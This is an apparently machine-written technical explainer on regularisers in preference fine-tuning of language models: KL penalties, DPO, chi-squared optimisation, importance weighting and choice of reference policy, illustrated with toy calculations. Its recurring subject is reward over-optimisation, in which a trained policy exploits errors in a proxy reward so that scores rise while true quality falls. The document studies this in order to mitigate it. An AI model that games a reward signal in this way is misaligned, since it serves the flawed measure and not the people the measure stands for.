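# Reward bonuses and likelihood penalties as regularisers in preference-based fine-tuning of language models

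## What is trained, and where extra terms can enter

Preference-based fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text, and usually supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers. In the preference stage, people, or other models standing in for them, compare two answers to the same prompt and record which is better. Training then makes answers like the better ones more probable. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits this stage mainly with shaping the style of a model's answers, and with a smaller gain in ability.

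Nobody can write down exactly what people want from an answer, so training maximises a learned score called the proxy reward. This score is learned from a finite number of comparisons and is wrong in places. Over-optimisation occurs when the proxy reward keeps rising but true quality stays flat or falls. Designers add terms to the training objective to limit this. They also add terms for other reasons, and some of those terms make over-optimisation harder to limit.

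### Comparisons and the reward model

A language model can be treated as a policy, π(y|x), which assigns a probability to every possible answer y to a prompt x. Designers measure the policy's drift from a fixed reference policy, π_ref, which is usually the model that preference training starts from. Each record in the preference dataset holds a prompt, a preferred answer y_w (for "win") and a rejected answer y_l (for "lose").

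Most of the theory assumes that these judgements follow the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Every answer has a true reward r(x, y) that nobody observes, and the probability that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two equally good answers each win half the time. An answer that is better by one point wins 73% of the time, and one that is better by five points wins about 99% of the time.

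A reward model is a network that estimates r. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual recipe. Take the supervised fine-tuned model, add a layer that outputs one number per answer, and choose the parameters that minimise the average over the dataset of

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

This loss is small where the preferred answer scores well above the rejected one.

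The preference data depend only on differences in reward between answers to the same prompt, so they don't determine the reward's overall level. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy. Some added terms do depend on the level, so the designer has to fix it by hand when using them. Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, do this by setting the average reward to zero under a chosen distribution of answers, the calibration distribution (π_cal).

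### Three answers and one comparison

A toy problem with no prompt and only three possible answers makes the rest easier to follow. Its dataset holds a single record, in which answer *a* was preferred to answer *b*. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) adapted the problem from an earlier one in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024).

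| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Reference probability | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Comparisons | 1 (won) | 1 (lost) | none |

The record happens to be right, but it is weak evidence, because under the Bradley-Terry model an annotator would pick b over a 38% of the time. There is no evidence about c. Coverage means how well the preference data represent the answers a policy would give, and here the data cover a and b but not c. A reward model that scores the three answers at 1, 0.5 and 5 fits the record exactly as well as one that scores them at 1, 0.5 and 0.

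### The objective and its solution

Given a reward, RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where the expectation runs over answers sampled from π. The second term is the KL penalty. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows large when the policy often gives answers that are rare under the reference policy. The weight β sets the price of drift. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for paying it: the policy stays near the answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it keeps some variety instead of collapsing onto single high-reward answers.

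The problem has an exact solution:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

or, for short, π ∝ π_ref exp(r/β). Here Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this is the maximum, take the logarithm of the solution and substitute for r in the objective. The objective becomes β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π_opt). Since log Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, the best choice is the policy that makes the divergence zero, which is π_opt itself.

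*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) treats the formula as a generalised Bayesian update, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood. The same objective covers reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, except that r comes from a program that checks whether an answer is correct. The algorithms used in practice optimise approximations to this objective, so the exact solution is best taken as the policy they move towards.

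In the toy problem, with the true rewards and β = 1, the solution gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.59, 0.36 and 0.05, and the average true reward rises from 0.675 to 0.77. With β = 0.1, the probability of a rises to 0.993. So if the reward is right, a small β does little harm beyond reducing variety.

With the faulty reward model that scores c at 5, and again with β = 1, the solution gives c a probability of 0.88. The average proxy reward rises from 1.18 under the reference policy to 4.51, while the average true reward falls from 0.675 to about 0.09. This over-optimisation occurs despite the KL penalty, and more comparisons between a and b would not prevent it. Xu and colleagues gave c a reference probability of exactly zero in their version, which rules out this failure because the solution multiplies the reference probability and so leaves it at zero. Real language models give almost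 every string some probability, so the version with 0.10 is more realistic.

### The DPO loss

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses the exact solution backwards. Rearranged, the formula expresses the reward through the policy that is best for it:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Rafailov and colleagues put this expression into the Bradley-Terry model. Z(x) is too expensive to compute for a language model, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels from the gap. What remains is a loss on the policy alone:

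L_DPO = −log σ( β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ),

averaged over the preference pairs. There is no separate reward model and no sampling during training. The quantity β log(π/π_ref) serves as an implicit reward.

Each step of DPO raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected answer. Both changes have the same weight, which grows as the implicit reward ranks the pair more wrongly. DPO therefore already contains a likelihood bonus (a training term that raises the policy's log-probability on given answers) and an equal likelihood penalty (a term that lowers it). Changing β rescales the step for each pair. Liu and colleagues note that it does not change the step's direction, and they give this as a reason to add a further term, which can change the direction.

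In the toy problem, the reference probabilities of a and b are equal, so the loss reduces to log(1 + (π(b)/π(a))^β), which does not include answer c. Any policy with π(b) = 0 and π(a) > 0 reaches the minimum, however much probability goes to c. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) and others report that the probability of preferred answers can fall during DPO, and the toy problem shows one way this can happen. Dropping the reward model therefore does not remove the coverage problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, also notes that strong optimisation can carry the policy beyond what the preference data cover, with or without a separate reward model.

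### Fixed data and fresh answers

In offline training, the preference dataset is fixed before training starts. The answers often come from the reference policy, and the policy being trained has no influence on which answers annotators judge. In online training, the dataset grows during training. Each round of online DPO, as described in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024), samples two answers to a new prompt from the current policy, has a person or a stronger model pick the better one, adds the pair to the dataset, and trains the policy again. A common variant collects a large batch of pairs from each policy and updates the policy less often.

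RLHF with a reward model generates new answers throughout training, but if the comparisons behind the reward model stay fixed, nobody checks the scores of those new answers. Liu and colleagues class this set-up as offline for that reason. It still differs from offline DPO in a way that matters for added terms. As Xu and colleagues note, the KL penalty in reinforcement learning applies to whatever the policy currently generates, including answers that no annotator compared. The DPO loss uses only the answers in its pairs.

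Online training can also correct mistakes that would persist offline. Suppose the policy drifts towards c because c's proxy reward is too high. In online training, an annotator soon compares c with a and prefers a most of the time, so the next round of training corrects the score. Theorists call an algorithm optimistic if it treats uncertain answers as better than estimated in order to try them, and pessimistic if it treats them as worse in order to avoid them. Optimism makes sense mainly in online training, where new judgements keep arriving.

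### What added terms are for

Extra terms are most often added to limit over-optimisation. Lambert describes bad cases in which models repeat text, suddenly switch languages, use many special characters, or produce mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but extremely wrong.

Another kind of term preserves abilities the model had before fine-tuning. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, reports that reinforcement learning made the model worse on public language-processing datasets. The remedy was to mix pretraining updates into the training. Preference data contain little of what these datasets measure, so the reward cannot be expected to maintain those abilities.

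A third aim is exploration, which pushes in the opposite direction. Xie and colleagues use "passive exploration" to mean sampling from the current policy with no mechanism that favours new answers. If a good answer is very improbable under the reference policy, this kind of sampling may go on for a very long time without producing it, so annotators never get the chance to reward it. Finally, designers may want diversity for its own sake, so that the model can give many different good answers to one prompt.

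A term that keeps the policy close to the reference policy helps limit over-optimisation but may well hinder exploration. Many regularisers have been proposed, but according to Lambert, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use a KL penalty to a reference policy, while many other regularisers stabilise one generation of models and are dropped from the next.

### Four places for a term

During reinforcement learning, the policy produces an answer and the reward model scores it. Before the update, the designer can add a reward bonus to the score or subtract a reward penalty. The KL penalty is usually applied at this point. The standard implementation gives each sampled answer a reward of r(x, y) − β(log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)). If the policy in the toy problem has moved to probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, each a it produces loses 0.69β and each b gains 2.2β.

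A term can enter earlier, when the designer fits the reward. In Lambert's example, the reward-model loss for Meta's Llama 2 requires a wider gap between the scores of two answers when annotators found one much better than the other. Mei and colleagues add a term that depends on the reward's value, meaning the highest score that any policy could reach on the KL-regularised objective with that reward. The two reward models from the toy record fit it equally well. With β = 1 and each reward shifted so that its average under the reference policy is zero, the one that scores c at 0 has a value of 0.05, and the one that scores c at 5 has a value of 1.65. Pessimistic fitting picks the first and optimistic fitting the second.

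The third place an extra term can enter is the likelihood the policy assigns to a reference dataset, a set of texts that the designer chooses and the policy need not have generated. InstructGPT's training raises the log-probability of pretraining text. Liu and colleagues add a term to the DPO loss that raises the log-probability of preferred answers. Xie and colleagues add one that lowers the log-probability of answers sampled from the reference policy.

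Other terms act on the shape of the whole distribution. The main example is entropy, H(π) = −E[log π(y|x)], which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability. The toy reference policy has an entropy of 0.95, compared with 1.10 for an even split among three answers.

The boundaries between these places are not firm. Mei and colleagues rewrite the KL-regularised objective, for policies that choose one token at a time, in a form that for whole answers is

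E[r(x, y) + β log π_ref(y|x)] + β H(π).

The KL penalty amounts to a reward bonus for answers that are probable under the reference policy, plus an entropy bonus. When the policy stands in for the reward, as in DPO, the extra term in the reward-fitting loss becomes a likelihood term on answers drawn from the distribution π_cal.

### The sign of a likelihood term and its data

A term that adds or subtracts a weighted average log-probability of some answers can have nearly opposite effects, depending on its sign and on which answers are averaged. In the toy problem, suppose training has moved the policy from 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 to 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and suppose the policy stores one adjustable score (a logit) per answer. Raising the average log-likelihood of answers from a distribution q then pushes the score of each answer y in proportion to q(y) − π(y), and lowering it pushes the score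 the opposite way.

| Added term | Push on a | Push on b | Push on c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood bonus on the preferred answer a | +0.40 | −0.30 | −0.10 |
| Likelihood bonus on samples from the reference policy | −0.15 | +0.15 | 0 |
| Likelihood penalty on samples from the reference policy | +0.15 | −0.15 | 0 |

The bonus on a and the penalty on reference samples both push a up, despite their opposite signs, while the bonus on reference samples pushes a down. On reference samples, the bonus undoes any drift from the reference policy and the penalty enlarges it, whether that drift is good or bad. At the start of training, when the policy still equals the reference policy, neither term on reference samples has any effect on average.

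Mei and colleagues' rule is consistent with this. Their term pushes the policy away from π_cal in online training, where new judgements can correct a bad change, and towards π_cal in offline training, where there are no new judgements. The rule depends on a sensible choice of π_cal, because pulling the policy towards poor answers would not protect it. The arithmetic is also simpler than real training, because a neural network shares its parameters among all answers. Changing the probability of one answer therefore changes the probabilities of others, including answers that appear in no dataset.

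## The KL penalty and stronger limits on drift

The KL penalty has two known weaknesses. Measuring it properly during training requires the policy's own answers, which offline methods never generate. The penalty also stays small when the policy makes rare answers much more likely, and the scores for those answers are often the least reliable.

### The penalty token by token

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, so the probability of the whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. The log-ratio between the policy and the reference policy is therefore a sum over tokens:

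log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = Σᵢ log(π(yᵢ|x, y₍<ᵢ₎)/π_ref(yᵢ|x, y₍<ᵢ₎)),

where yᵢ is the i-th token and y₍<ᵢ₎ stands for the tokens before it. The usual algorithm for RLHF is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, write its reward for token i as the score of the whole answer minus β times the i-th term of this sum.

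Suppose the policy gives the three tokens of a short answer probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, and the reference policy gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3. The log-ratios are 0.69, 0 and 1.10. With β = 0.1, the penalties are 0.07, 0 and 0.11. Splitting the penalty by token applies it where the drift happened. As with whole answers, a token that the policy has made less likely receives a small bonus.

PPO also limits how much one update can change token probabilities. It clips the ratio between the new policy's probabilities and those of π_t, the recent policy that generated the current batch of answers. Clipping does not use π_ref, so many small updates can still move the policy far from it.

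### The penalty inside DPO

In DPO the penalty is present only through the formula from which the loss comes. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, show how much of it survives. Write ρ for the log-ratio of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected answer. Near the start of training, where ρ is close to zero, the DPO loss for one pair is approximately

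−log σ(βρ) ≈ log 2 − βρ/2 + β²ρ²/8.

The linear term rewards a wider gap between the two answers, and the squared term penalises it. If both answers come from the current policy, the gradient of the average squared term is proportional to the gradient of the KL divergence, so the squared term works as a KL penalty.

In offline training the answers come from the reference policy, and the match holds only while the trained policy stays close to it. As the two diverge, the gradient of the squared term includes a growing extra term that lowers the probability of both answers in a pair. Probabilities sum to one, so the lost probability goes to answers outside the dataset. The implicit penalty therefore becomes less effective as the policy drifts.

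### A milder error in the toy problem

In the toy problem, a proxy that scored c at 5 gave c most of the probability at β = 1. Now suppose the proxy scores a and b correctly, at 1 and 0.5, and scores c at 2 instead of 0. The exact solution gives:

| | a | b | c | KL | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.675 |
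| β = 2 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 1.48 | 0.39 |

Raising β from 0.5 to 2 cuts the share of c from about 55% to about 17%. But the average true reward at β = 2 is still below the reference policy's, and no other β raises it above that level. When β is large, the change in average true reward is roughly the covariance between the true and proxy rewards under the reference policy, divided by β. Here that covariance is slightly negative, so even a small amount of optimisation towards the proxy lowers the average true reward.

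If the error is smaller and the proxy scores c at 1.2, the average true reward instead rises from 0.675 to 0.70 at about β = 0.6, then falls to 0.38 at β = 0.1 as β decreases. Experiments with language models mostly show this rise and fall.

### Over-optimisation against a reward model

The standard experiment comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgements to track how quality changes during optimisation was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of these pairs, then optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy. Because the gold model can score any answer,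 they could measure "true" quality throughout.

They optimised in two ways. One was PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the initial policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Best-of-n has a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n from the initial policy, or about 6 for n = 1,000. Under both methods the gold reward first rose and later fell while the proxy reward went on rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold reward R well:

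best-of-n: R(d) = d(A − B d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(A − B log d)

A and B are fitted constants that change smoothly with the size of the proxy. The first curve peaks at d = A/(2B) and the second at d = e^(A/B − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted the results when they tested it at n = 60,000.

Training the proxy reward models on more comparisons gave higher gold rewards and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies hardly beat chance, whatever their size. Quadrupling the amount of data helped, but making four passes over the same data did not. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the smaller policy, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL.

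Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach similar points on the reward curves. A KL limit that works for one method is therefore a poor guide to the right limit for another. The gold model was also a neural network of the same family as the proxies, and its labels contained no noise. Human judgements differ in both respects, so the shape of the curves is more likely to carry over to them than the exact numbers.

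### The same curve in direct methods

Over-optimisation is harder to define for DPO, which has no separate proxy reward to compare with quality. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) plotted win rates against KL instead. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare each model's summaries with those in the dataset. They tested DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC. IPO penalises the squared distance between the gap in implicit rewards and a fixed target, while SLiC stops widening the gap once it reaches a margin.

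With all three losses, win rate rose and then fell as the KL increased. Under weak regularisation, it peaked after about a quarter of a single pass through the data, then fell while the KL kept increasing. The smallest model drifted furthest, and its win rate started to fall almost at once. IPO kept the KL lower than the other two losses did at the same β, and it showed little or no over-optimisation with the largest model.

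Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL. But a quadratic in the square root of the KL fitted about as well as the formula, so the data do not distinguish between the two.

The point where the win rate peaks is hard to find in practice. Within each model size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relation between the win rate and either the training loss or the accuracy with which the implicit reward ranked pairs. A designer who watches only these statistics would not notice the decline. A length penalty changed the shape of the curve but did not remove the over-optimisation.

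They attribute the decline to the loss, which does not constrain the probability of unseen answers, as the toy problem with one record showed. Contradictory records have a similar effect. If one annotator prefers a to b and another prefers b to a, any policy that gives a and b equal probability minimises the DPO loss, even if it gives nearly all the probability to a third answer, c.

### How much drift the data can support

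Neither set of experiments gave a rule for how the useful amount of drift depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, every possible answer has an independent true reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. If the dataset has M comparisons and the policy may drift by a KL of at most K, then no policy can gain more over the base policy than

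σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

K appears in this bound because extreme values are rare in a normal distribution, and a policy that stays close to the base policy cannot pick out many of them. The term with M depends only on the answers that annotators have compared, because the others are average in expectation. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of N normal draws lies about σ√(2 log N) above the average.

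Drift beyond about log(pM) therefore brings no benefit. Ignoring p, doubling the useful KL divergence requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-model design with newer models. The gold model was Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and formed up to 300,000 pairs. Their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation, more than formulas with linear or square-root growth in the data, and it also held when the labels were noisy. They optimised by best-of-n and by reweighting the base policy, not by reinforcement learning.

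The bound levels off because it describes the best possible use of the comparisons, whereas the curves of Gao and colleagues eventually fall. A proxy that gives high scores to unseen answers does worse than the bound. A reward model can also do better than the bound by generalising from one answer to similar ones, which the assumption of independent rewards rules out.

### Better quality or an earlier stop

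Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty in reinforcement learning and found no sign that it steered training towards better policies. At a given KL from the initial policy, the gold reward was the same whatever the value of the penalty coefficient β. A larger β only made the gold reward settle sooner, much as stopping the run early would. Penalised runs reached a higher proxy reward at the same KL but no higher gold reward, so the gap between the two was wider. Because of these findings, they switched the penalty off in all their other experiments. They also warn that the result may depend heavily on the training settings.

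A simple calculation makes the finding less surprising. Suppose each training step multiplies the probability of every answer by e^(ηr), with step size η, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. After k steps without a penalty, the policy is proportional to π_ref e^(kηr), which is exactly the KL-regularised solution with β = 1/(kη). The unpenalised run passes through every policy that some β would have produced, so stopping at the right moment gives the same result as choosing the right β. Real networks follow this path only roughly, because they share parameters among answers and learn from noisy samples, so a penalty could still help or hurt somewhat.

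The early peaks in direct methods support the same conclusion, since with a weak penalty, a quarter of a pass through the training data was often better than a full one. On this evidence, a KL penalty probably adds little to the best attainable quality. It is still useful for slowing drift, because designers usually cannot measure true quality and so do not know when to stop training.

PPO's limit on the size of each update also slows the drift from the initial policy. Gao and colleagues saw less over-optimisation with this indirect limit than with an explicit KL penalty, and they say they do not know why.

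### When reward errors are heavy-tailed

A KL penalty may fail more completely if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare but more common than under a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), which He and colleagues cite, states in its subtitle that KL regularisation does not mitigate errors of this type.

Suppose that, among answers from the reference policy, the proxy's error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ and is independent of true quality. Answers with errors above one million then occur with probability 10⁻¹⁸. Consider a policy that draws 0.1% of its answers from this set and otherwise copies the reference policy. Its average proxy reward is more than 1,000 points higher than the reference policy's, but its average true quality is no better. Its KL from the reference policy is only about 0.03, because KL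 grows with the logarithm of how much more often the policy gives the rare answers.

Moving a smaller share of answers further into the tail raises the proxy reward again and lowers the KL. No positive β prevents this, and in the idealised problem Z(x) is infinite, so there is no best policy to converge to.

If the errors are instead normal with the same variance, a KL of 0.03 allows the average error to rise by at most about 0.2. The inequality that sets this limit also gives the K term in Aouad and colleagues' bound. The inequality requires the average of e^(t × error) to be finite for some positive t, but that average is infinite when the errors have a heavy upper tail.

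How far this applies to actual reward models is an empirical question. Gao and colleagues show that true reward always rises with proxy reward if the proxy is the sum of the true reward and independent noise, both normally distributed. In their experiments, true reward eventually falls as proxy reward rises, so at least one of these assumptions fails, but heavy tails are only one possible reason. With a length limit, a language model has only finitely many possible answers, so the infinite case is an idealisation.

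Designers can also clip the reward. If all scores lie in an interval of length R, a policy with a KL divergence of K from the reference model can raise the average proxy reward by at most R√(K/2). But clipping does not deal with poor coverage, since the KL penalty still fails in the toy problem, where every reward is small.

### Chi-squared preference optimisation

The chi-squared (χ²) divergence charges much more for rare answers. Write w for the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). Then

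D_χ²(π‖π_ref) = ½ E_ref[(w − 1)²] = ½(E_π[w] − 1),

where the subscripts show which policy the answers come from. If the policy makes an answer 1,000 times as likely as before, a KL penalty costs it 6.9β each time it gives the answer, and a χ² penalty costs it about 500β. The policy in the heavy-tailed example has a KL of 0.03 and a χ² divergence of about 5 × 10¹¹.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that χ² is the right quantity because it measures how well the reward model's accuracy carries over to a new policy. Suppose the model has a root-mean-square error of ε on answers from the reference policy. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

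E_π[|error|] = E_ref[w |error|] ≤ √(E_ref[w²]) · ε = √C(π) · ε,

where C(π) = E_π[w] = 1 + 2D_χ². The number C(π) is a coverage coefficient. In the toy problem, a policy that always answers a has a coefficient of 1/0.45, or 2.2, and one that always answers c has a coefficient of 10. A penalty on C(π) is therefore a form of pessimism, since it costs the policy most where the reward model is likely to be wrong.

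Their algorithm, χ²-Preference Optimization (χPO), changes one function in the DPO loss. It replaces log w with φ(w) = w + log w:

L_χPO = −log σ( clip[ βφ(w_w) − βφ(w_l) ] ),

where w_w and w_l are the ratios for the preferred and rejected answers. The clip keeps the gap between −2R_max and 2R_max, and R_max is the largest possible true reward when the smallest is zero. The log term corresponds to an ordinary KL penalty. Huang and colleagues keep it because the best policy under a pure χ² penalty can give some answers a probability of exactly zero, and then the rearrangement behind DPO no longer works.

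Under the mixed penalty, the best policy can raise an answer's probability by a factor of at most roughly 1 + R_max/β. Under a KL penalty, the factor can be as large as e^(R_max/β). For R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 11 and 22,000.

In the toy problem with c scored at 2 and β = 0.5, the mixed penalty gives c a probability of 23%, against 55% under KL. This comparison overstates the mixed penalty's advantage, because at equal β it is stronger than KL and also limits good changes. A KL penalty with β = 1 is a fairer match. Both penalties then reach an average true reward of about 0.77 with a correct proxy, but with the faulty proxy the average falls to 0.59 under KL and 0.63 under the mixed penalty. The advantage is small because c was not very rare to begin with.

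It is much larger in an example by Huang and colleagues with four answers. The version for 100 comparisons is:

| | Safe | Rare and good | Rare and bad | Common and bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.49 |
| True reward | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

About 13% of datasets of 100 pairs contain neither rare answer. The fit then cannot distinguish the true reward from one that swaps the values of the two rare answers. If it returns the swapped reward, the KL solution with β = 0.1 gives the rare bad answer 60% of the probability, and the average true reward falls from 0.255 under the reference policy to 0.20. The mixed penalty instead gives that answer 3%, and the average true reward rises to 0.47.

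Tuning β separately for the KL penalty and the mixed penalty narrows the gap between them but doesn't close it. The best scores are then about 0.42 with KL and 0.48 with the mixed penalty, while a policy that always gave the safe answer would score 0.5. As the dataset grows, the shortfall shrinks exponentially more slowly for DPO than for χPO.

### The coverage guarantee and its price

The formal result compares the trained policy π̂ with any other policy π* that a designer might have hoped for. Let J be the average true reward and n the number of comparisons. With a suitable β and with probability at least 1 − δ, χPO satisfies

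J(π*) − J(π̂) ≲ V e^(2R_max) √( C(π*) log(|Π|/δ) / n ),

where |Π| is the number of policies the network can represent, V bounds the gaps between implicit rewards, and ≲ hides a constant factor. The only coverage coefficient in the bound is that of π*. The trained policy will therefore do nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, given enough comparisons. For DPO the number of comparisons needed depends on the worst-covered policy in the whole class, even if the best policy is well covered.

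The guarantee assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that both answers in each pair come from the reference policy, and that the network can represent the ideal policy. The factor e^(2R_max) is about 22,000 for R_max = 5, so the bound does not give a practical sample size. Huang and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can achieve the same kind of guarantee for general preferences, where A may be preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

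They tested χPO on Reddit summaries with a Pythia model of 1 billion parameters. GPT-4o judged the win rates, which are averages over three runs:

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the best setting for each, the difference between χPO and DPO is well within the standard errors of 1.3 and 2.1 points. χPO's advantage in this test is that it tolerates bad settings. Longer training or a small β ruins DPO's performance but lowers χPO's score by only a few points. Some of that tolerance must come from the mixed penalty being stronger at the same β, as in the toy problem. Huang and colleagues say the robustness covers "two orders of magnitude" of β, but the results in the table span a factor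 of ten. The test also used only one small model, so it doesn't show how χPO behaves at the scale of current systems.

### Importance-sampling corrections

Nguyen and colleagues leave the divergence alone and try to repair the way offline training estimates it. Importance sampling is a standard method for estimating an average under one distribution from samples of another, by giving more weight to the samples that the first distribution favours. They multiply the DPO loss for each pair by

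(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) · (π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)).

Pairs that the current policy would often produce now count for more, and pairs that it has become unlikely to produce count for less. If the two policies give positive probability to the same answers, the weighted loss equals the online DPO loss on average, and its squared term again has the gradient of the KL penalty.

These weights are products over every token of two answers, so they can become very large. Nguyen and colleagues cap them, which stabilises training but introduces some bias. In a small numerical example with four answers, the gradient of the ordinary squared term aligned less and less with the KL gradient as β fell, and eventually pointed away from it. With importance weights, the two gradients stayed closely aligned. In their experiments with language models, Nguyen and colleagues report less over-optimisation than with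 other regularised methods, especially at low β.

In the toy problem, if the policy has moved to 0.33, 0.12 and 0.55, the correction reduces the weight on the single record from 1 to about 0.2. Training then slows down, and the policy is less likely to drift further. But reweighting the comparison of a with b adds no information about c, the answer missing from the data.

However, coverage may not fully explain the gap between online and offline methods. Nguyen and colleagues cite experiments by Tang and colleagues in which offline methods degraded more than online methods at high KL, and neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data convincingly explained the difference.

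### Setting β

Instead of fixing β in advance, a designer can set a target for the KL, raising β when the measured KL is above the target and lowering it when it is below. For exact solutions, a KL target and a fixed β are interchangeable. With c scored at 2, a target of 0.03 yields the same policy as β = 2, and a target of 0.67 yields the same policy as β = 0.5. Adapting β is convenient because the right β depends on the scale of the reward, which differs between reward models. But it controls only the amount of drift, so it would still allow harmful drift towards c until the KL reached the target.

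Theory gives some guidance on how the limit should change with more data. According to Aouad and colleagues, the KL budget should grow like log(pM). According to Huang and colleagues, β can be set proportional to 1/√n without knowing the policy to be matched, though the bound then contains C(π*) instead of its square root. Neither rule gives a starting value. The share p is a stylised quantity that nobody measures, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to find the best β from data, because the best β depends on the unknown true rewards.

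### Choosing the reference policy

The reference policy does not have to be the model that training starts from. He et al. list alternatives from earlier work, including several reference models at once, a model already trained with DPO, and a reference that changes during training. Some methods drop the reference, for example when a program can verify the answers.

Their own proposal combines the initial policy π_0 with the recent policy π_t. They argue that PPO confines the policy to answers that satisfy both its clip and its KL penalty, and that this overlap shrinks as π_t moves away from π_0. Their objective uses one weighted penalty instead:

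E[A(x, y)] − β( α KL(π‖π_0) + (1 − α) KL(π‖π_t) ),

where the advantage A is the reward minus the average reward for the prompt, and α lies between 0 and 1. This is the same as a single KL penalty towards a reference policy proportional to π_0^α π_t^(1−α), which moves as training proceeds.

In their formula, the best policy at each step is proportional to π_0^α π_t^(1−α) exp(A/β). If the reward stays fixed and every step is exact, repeating the update leads to a policy proportional to π_0 exp(r/(αβ)), which is the ordinary KL solution with αβ in place of β. In the toy problem with α = 0.1 and β = 5, the first step gives c a probability of only 12%, but repeated updates raise it to 55%, the same as an ordinary penalty with β = 0.5. Replacing the reference policy after every round has a similar effect, and k rounds with weight β are equivalent to one round with weight β/k. Moving the reference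 makes the change more gradual, but it leads to policies that a fixed penalty with a smaller β would also reach.

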